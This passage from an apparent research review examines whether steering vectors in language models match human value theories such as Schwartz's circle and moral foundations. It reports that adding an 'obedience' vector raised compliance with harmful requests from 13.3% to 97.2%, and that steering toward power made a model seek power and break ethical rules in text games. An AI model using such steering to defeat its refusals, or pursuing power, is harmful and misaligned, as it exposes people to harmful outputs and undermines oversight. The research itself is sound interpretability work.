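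Simple algebra predicts a figure close to this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and n the average for the shared neutral text, and suppose that all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The two directions are a₁ − n and a₂ − n. Their dot product is n · n = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. The directions are similar only because the researcher subtracted the same n from both averages.

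The measured similarity between directions also depends on how they are calculated. Reblitz-Richardson also studied six categories from *moral foundations theory*, which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.41 when they were calculated as differences between averages and 0.22 when they were taken from trained probes.

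The choice of layer can reverse a direction's meaning. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each of five moral foundations and tested it on human-labelled Reddit posts. Posts about a foundation should score higher on its vector than posts about ordinary social norms. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only to predict text, they typically scored lower in 33% of layers. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, this happened in 4% of layers.

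### Schwartz's circle of values

The most detailed comparison between a model's geometry and a psychological theory uses Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone), are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as independence of thought and conformity, tend to conflict. Human questionnaire data fit the circle only approximately.

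Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors fit it. They used a version with 20 values and assembled about 26,000 examples, mostly from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't. For each value, they drew 200 examples and built a steering vector with each of seven methods.

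With 20 values, neighbours on the circle are 18 degrees apart. The theoretical similarity of two values k steps apart is therefore

T = cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. To get the corresponding figures for the model, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and calculated the cosine for every pair. They then checked whether the 190 pairs came in the same order in both lists, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

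The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. The last column gives the percentage-point increase in how often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

| How the method steers | Match with the circle, base model | Match after instruction tuning | Gain on the target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
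| Difference between average activations (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotation towards a direction (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Gradual path through activation space (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Vector trained on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Imitation of a small training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
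| No steering, average activations only | 0.22 | 0.13 | |

The first four methods derive the vector from the model's activations on contrasting answers, and all of them matched the circle to some degree. The next three adjust the vector until the model gives the desired answers, and none matched it significantly. Yet OPT steered the model about as well as SphericalSteer. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that an optimisation method can return any vector that produces the right answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to represent the value.

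The separation is less clear in Llama 3.1-8B, where the first three methods gained 17.6 to 19.9 points and the trained vectors only 6.0 to 7.5. But ODESteer and BiPO still gave similar control with different geometry. ODESteer gained 6.6 points and matched the circle at 0.31, while BiPO gained 6.3 points and matched it at 0.11.

A rank correlation of 0.51 is only a moderate match. The reported probability of getting it by chance, below one in ten trillion, is too small because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, even though each of the 20 vectors appears in 19 of them. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the values and count how often a random order fits the circle as well as the real one.

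Some of the match may also come from how crowdworkers labeled the arguments. Many arguments had several labels, and if people often apply "benevolence" and "universalism" to the same argument, the two vectors will be similar because they share examples. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half of the arguments had a single label. The best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of unsteered activations from 0.22 to 0.12. They attribute some of the fall to the change in the sample. The difference between the two families of methods remained in this sample, in a fresh sample, and when they reworded every question and answer.

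Subtracting the average vector can make the cosine between two similar vectors negative. For example, if 20 vectors all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, subtracting their average would turn every cosine into −0.05. A negative cosine in this analysis therefore shows only that two values are less alike than most pairs, not that the model represents them as opposites. The step is still reasonable, since psychologists often adjust people's ratings in a similar way.

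The strongest evidence from Abootorabi and colleagues comes from steering rather than angles. They steered the models towards one value and measured how often the models chose answers expressing each of the other 19. They corrected for some vectors being stronger overall and some values being easier to raise, then averaged the results by distance around the circle. They scored how consistently the effect declined with distance, with 1 meaning that it fell at every step. Qwen's scores were 0.33 to 0.83 for the first four methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the trained vectors. Llama's were 0.43 to 0.99 for the first four and negative for the trained vectors. Methods whose vectors matched the circle more closely therefore had more human-like side effects. However, a method's match with the circle predicted these side effects only slightly better than its gain on the target value did, and the comparison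 covered just seven methods in two models.

### Everyday meanings and moral foundations

Models' internal geometry matches human judgments more closely for the meanings of ordinary words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each of 32 scales, the researchers used ten pairs of opposites to build a direction in the models. The correlation between the words' positions along these directions and the average human ratings was above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst.

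The angles between the directions also predicted which scales go together in the survey. When the researchers steered the word "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, the model became more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of scales, these side effects were roughly proportional to the cosines of those angles, as vector addition suggests. Steering changed only the activations for the word itself, not those from which the model produced its answer, so it did not directly raise the probability of printing "soft".

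This is good evidence that angles inside a model can carry human meaning. But the survey correlations are across words. They show that things people find beautiful also tend to strike them as soft, not that a person who rates everything as beautiful also rates everything as soft. The study therefore compares the model with associations that people share, while a construct such as altruism describes differences between people.

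Yu and colleagues make a similar case for moral foundations, using 14 models from four families. In all seven base models, the vectors for the five foundations separated Reddit posts about each foundation from posts about social norms. Steering along the vectors changed answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also changed answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and a question about political ideology, and reproduced the link found in people between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire this structure from text alone and that later training only rearranges it.

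The two sets of posts were only weakly separated in places, by as little as 0.16 standard deviations. Building vectors that separate five categories also doesn't show that those five are the natural way to divide morality, because researchers could build vectors for many other divisions.

In moral foundations theory, care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. The theory therefore also predicts that directions will be more alike within each of these two families than between them. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different families. Abootorabi and colleagues did find greater similarity within families, by 0.04 to 0.10 on the cosine scale, for their first four methods.

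Neither result is strong, because six directions are too few to test a theory about how they group. Reblitz-Richardson's six categories can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would arise by chance one time in ten. Abootorabi and colleagues used a version with families of two and four, which allows 15 divisions, so for any single method and model the lowest possible probability of a chance result is about 7%.

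### Do these matches reflect values or knowledge about values?

A direction in a model's internal geometry can represent a concept accurately without showing that the model is disposed to act on it, just as a historian of crime can explain greed in detail without being greedy. A model needs some representation of altruism to summarise a novel about a saint, and some representation of selfishness to play a selfish character when instructed.

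Much simpler systems contain the same kind of structure. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) used GloVe, a fixed table that assigns each word a list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. Directions for 27 emotions fell roughly where psychologists would place them, with joy and admiration among the pleasant emotions and anger and fear among the unpleasant ones. Of five broad personality traits, neuroticism came out as unpleasant and agitated, and conscientiousness as pleasant and calm. The fit for agreeableness, the trait closest to altruism, was not statistically significant. Plisiecki used human ratings and questionnaire answers to find the directions, so not all of the structure came from the table. Still, a table of words makes no choices and cannot be conscientious, so a system can contain a sensible arrangement of traits without having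 those traits.

The effect of instruction tuning also favours the explanation based on knowledge. Schwartz's circle was clearest in base models, which have learned to continue text by anyone, and became fainter after the training that gives a model a more consistent character. If the circle reflected the model's own values, one would expect it to become clearer after tuning, although tuning could also make values more consistent while disturbing the angles that researchers measure. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that vectors for related values resembled one another, but that other parts of the pattern conflicted with the human one. It similarly concludes that the model has some understanding of human values but may not hold a consistent set of its own.

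In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared the values a model expresses unasked with those it expresses on request. They built two vectors for each of ten Schwartz values. For the first, they collected a model's answers to real users' questions without any instruction about values, and contrasted the answers that expressed the value with those that didn't. For the second, they did the same after telling the model to prioritise that value.

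The two vectors overlapped only partly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the unprompted vector raised scores on an English values questionnaire by 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and the prompted one raised them by 2.44. When the researchers removed each vector's component along the other, the gains fell to 0.23 and 1.31, respectively. The vectors' shared parts roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, but the differences between them did not.

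Those differences were similar for all ten values, and they seem to represent obedience. When Han and colleagues added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also prompted it to comply with harmful requests, the success rate of such requests on one test rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A vector built from a prompt about a value can therefore contain a general tendency to follow prompts. Contrasting an altruistic instruction with a selfish one, as Sun and Zhang did, should cancel much of this tendency because the model obeys in both cases, but contrasting an instruction with no instruction would not cancel it.

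The shared part looks like a concept, since the model uses it both when it plays a role and when it answers by default. It can also affect behaviour outside questionnaires. In a set of text-based adventure games, steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards power made it seek power and break ethical rules more often, and steering it towards benevolence had the opposite effect. This doesn't show how much the concept affects behaviour without steering.

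All these studies begin with a human word and look for a matching direction. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that such methods are especially good at finding the overlap between a model's distinctions and human ones. A model may also use distinctions that people have no name for, and researchers could locate one and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. For instance, a model might have a single direction for "the sort of answer that evaluators reward", which covers even splits, politeness and cautious advice, and no separate disposition towards altruism. A researcher looking for altruism would find that direction, see gifts increase and mislabel it as altruism.

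### Evidence that would link a direction to a construct

Researchers are justified in calling a direction "altruism" only if it doesn't depend on how they found it. They could extract it from several kinds of text, with different neutral baselines and at neighbouring layers, and check whether the resulting vectors have the same effects on the model's choices. Similar effects are better evidence than a high cosine similarity between the vectors, because cosine similarity depends on how each coordinate is scaled.

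The reading should also predict what the model does when nobody steers it. Researchers could record the reading just before the model decides whether to share something it needs, and again while it predicts what a generous stranger would do in the same position. If the reading is high both times but the model keeps everything for itself, the direction represents the idea of altruism. If the reading before the model's own decisions predicts how much it shares, including across requests that have the same wording but different stakes, the direction is more likely to be part of a disposition.

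Neither check shows that the direction tracks how individuals differ in altruism. To test that, researchers need many models that differ in generosity, such as variants of one model trained on different mixtures of text. Because the variants start from the same weights, a direction found in the original should mean roughly the same thing in all of them, although researchers would have to confirm this. They could then test whether variants with higher readings share more, and whether readings for altruism, trust and fairness correlate across variants as the corresponding scores do across people. Those correlations would be more directly comparable to the human data than the angles between directions are.

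Researchers can also run a version of the test on models that Borsboom and colleagues considered impossible in people, because a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one. Suppose that variants whose reading is one unit higher give $6 more in a dictator game. If the same process operates within each variant, steering a single variant up by one unit should raise its gift by about $6. If steering has no effect, the reading only correlates with some other result of training that makes models generous. If steering raises the gift but the variants hardly differ in their readings, the direction controls generosity but doesn't explain why some variants are more generous than others.
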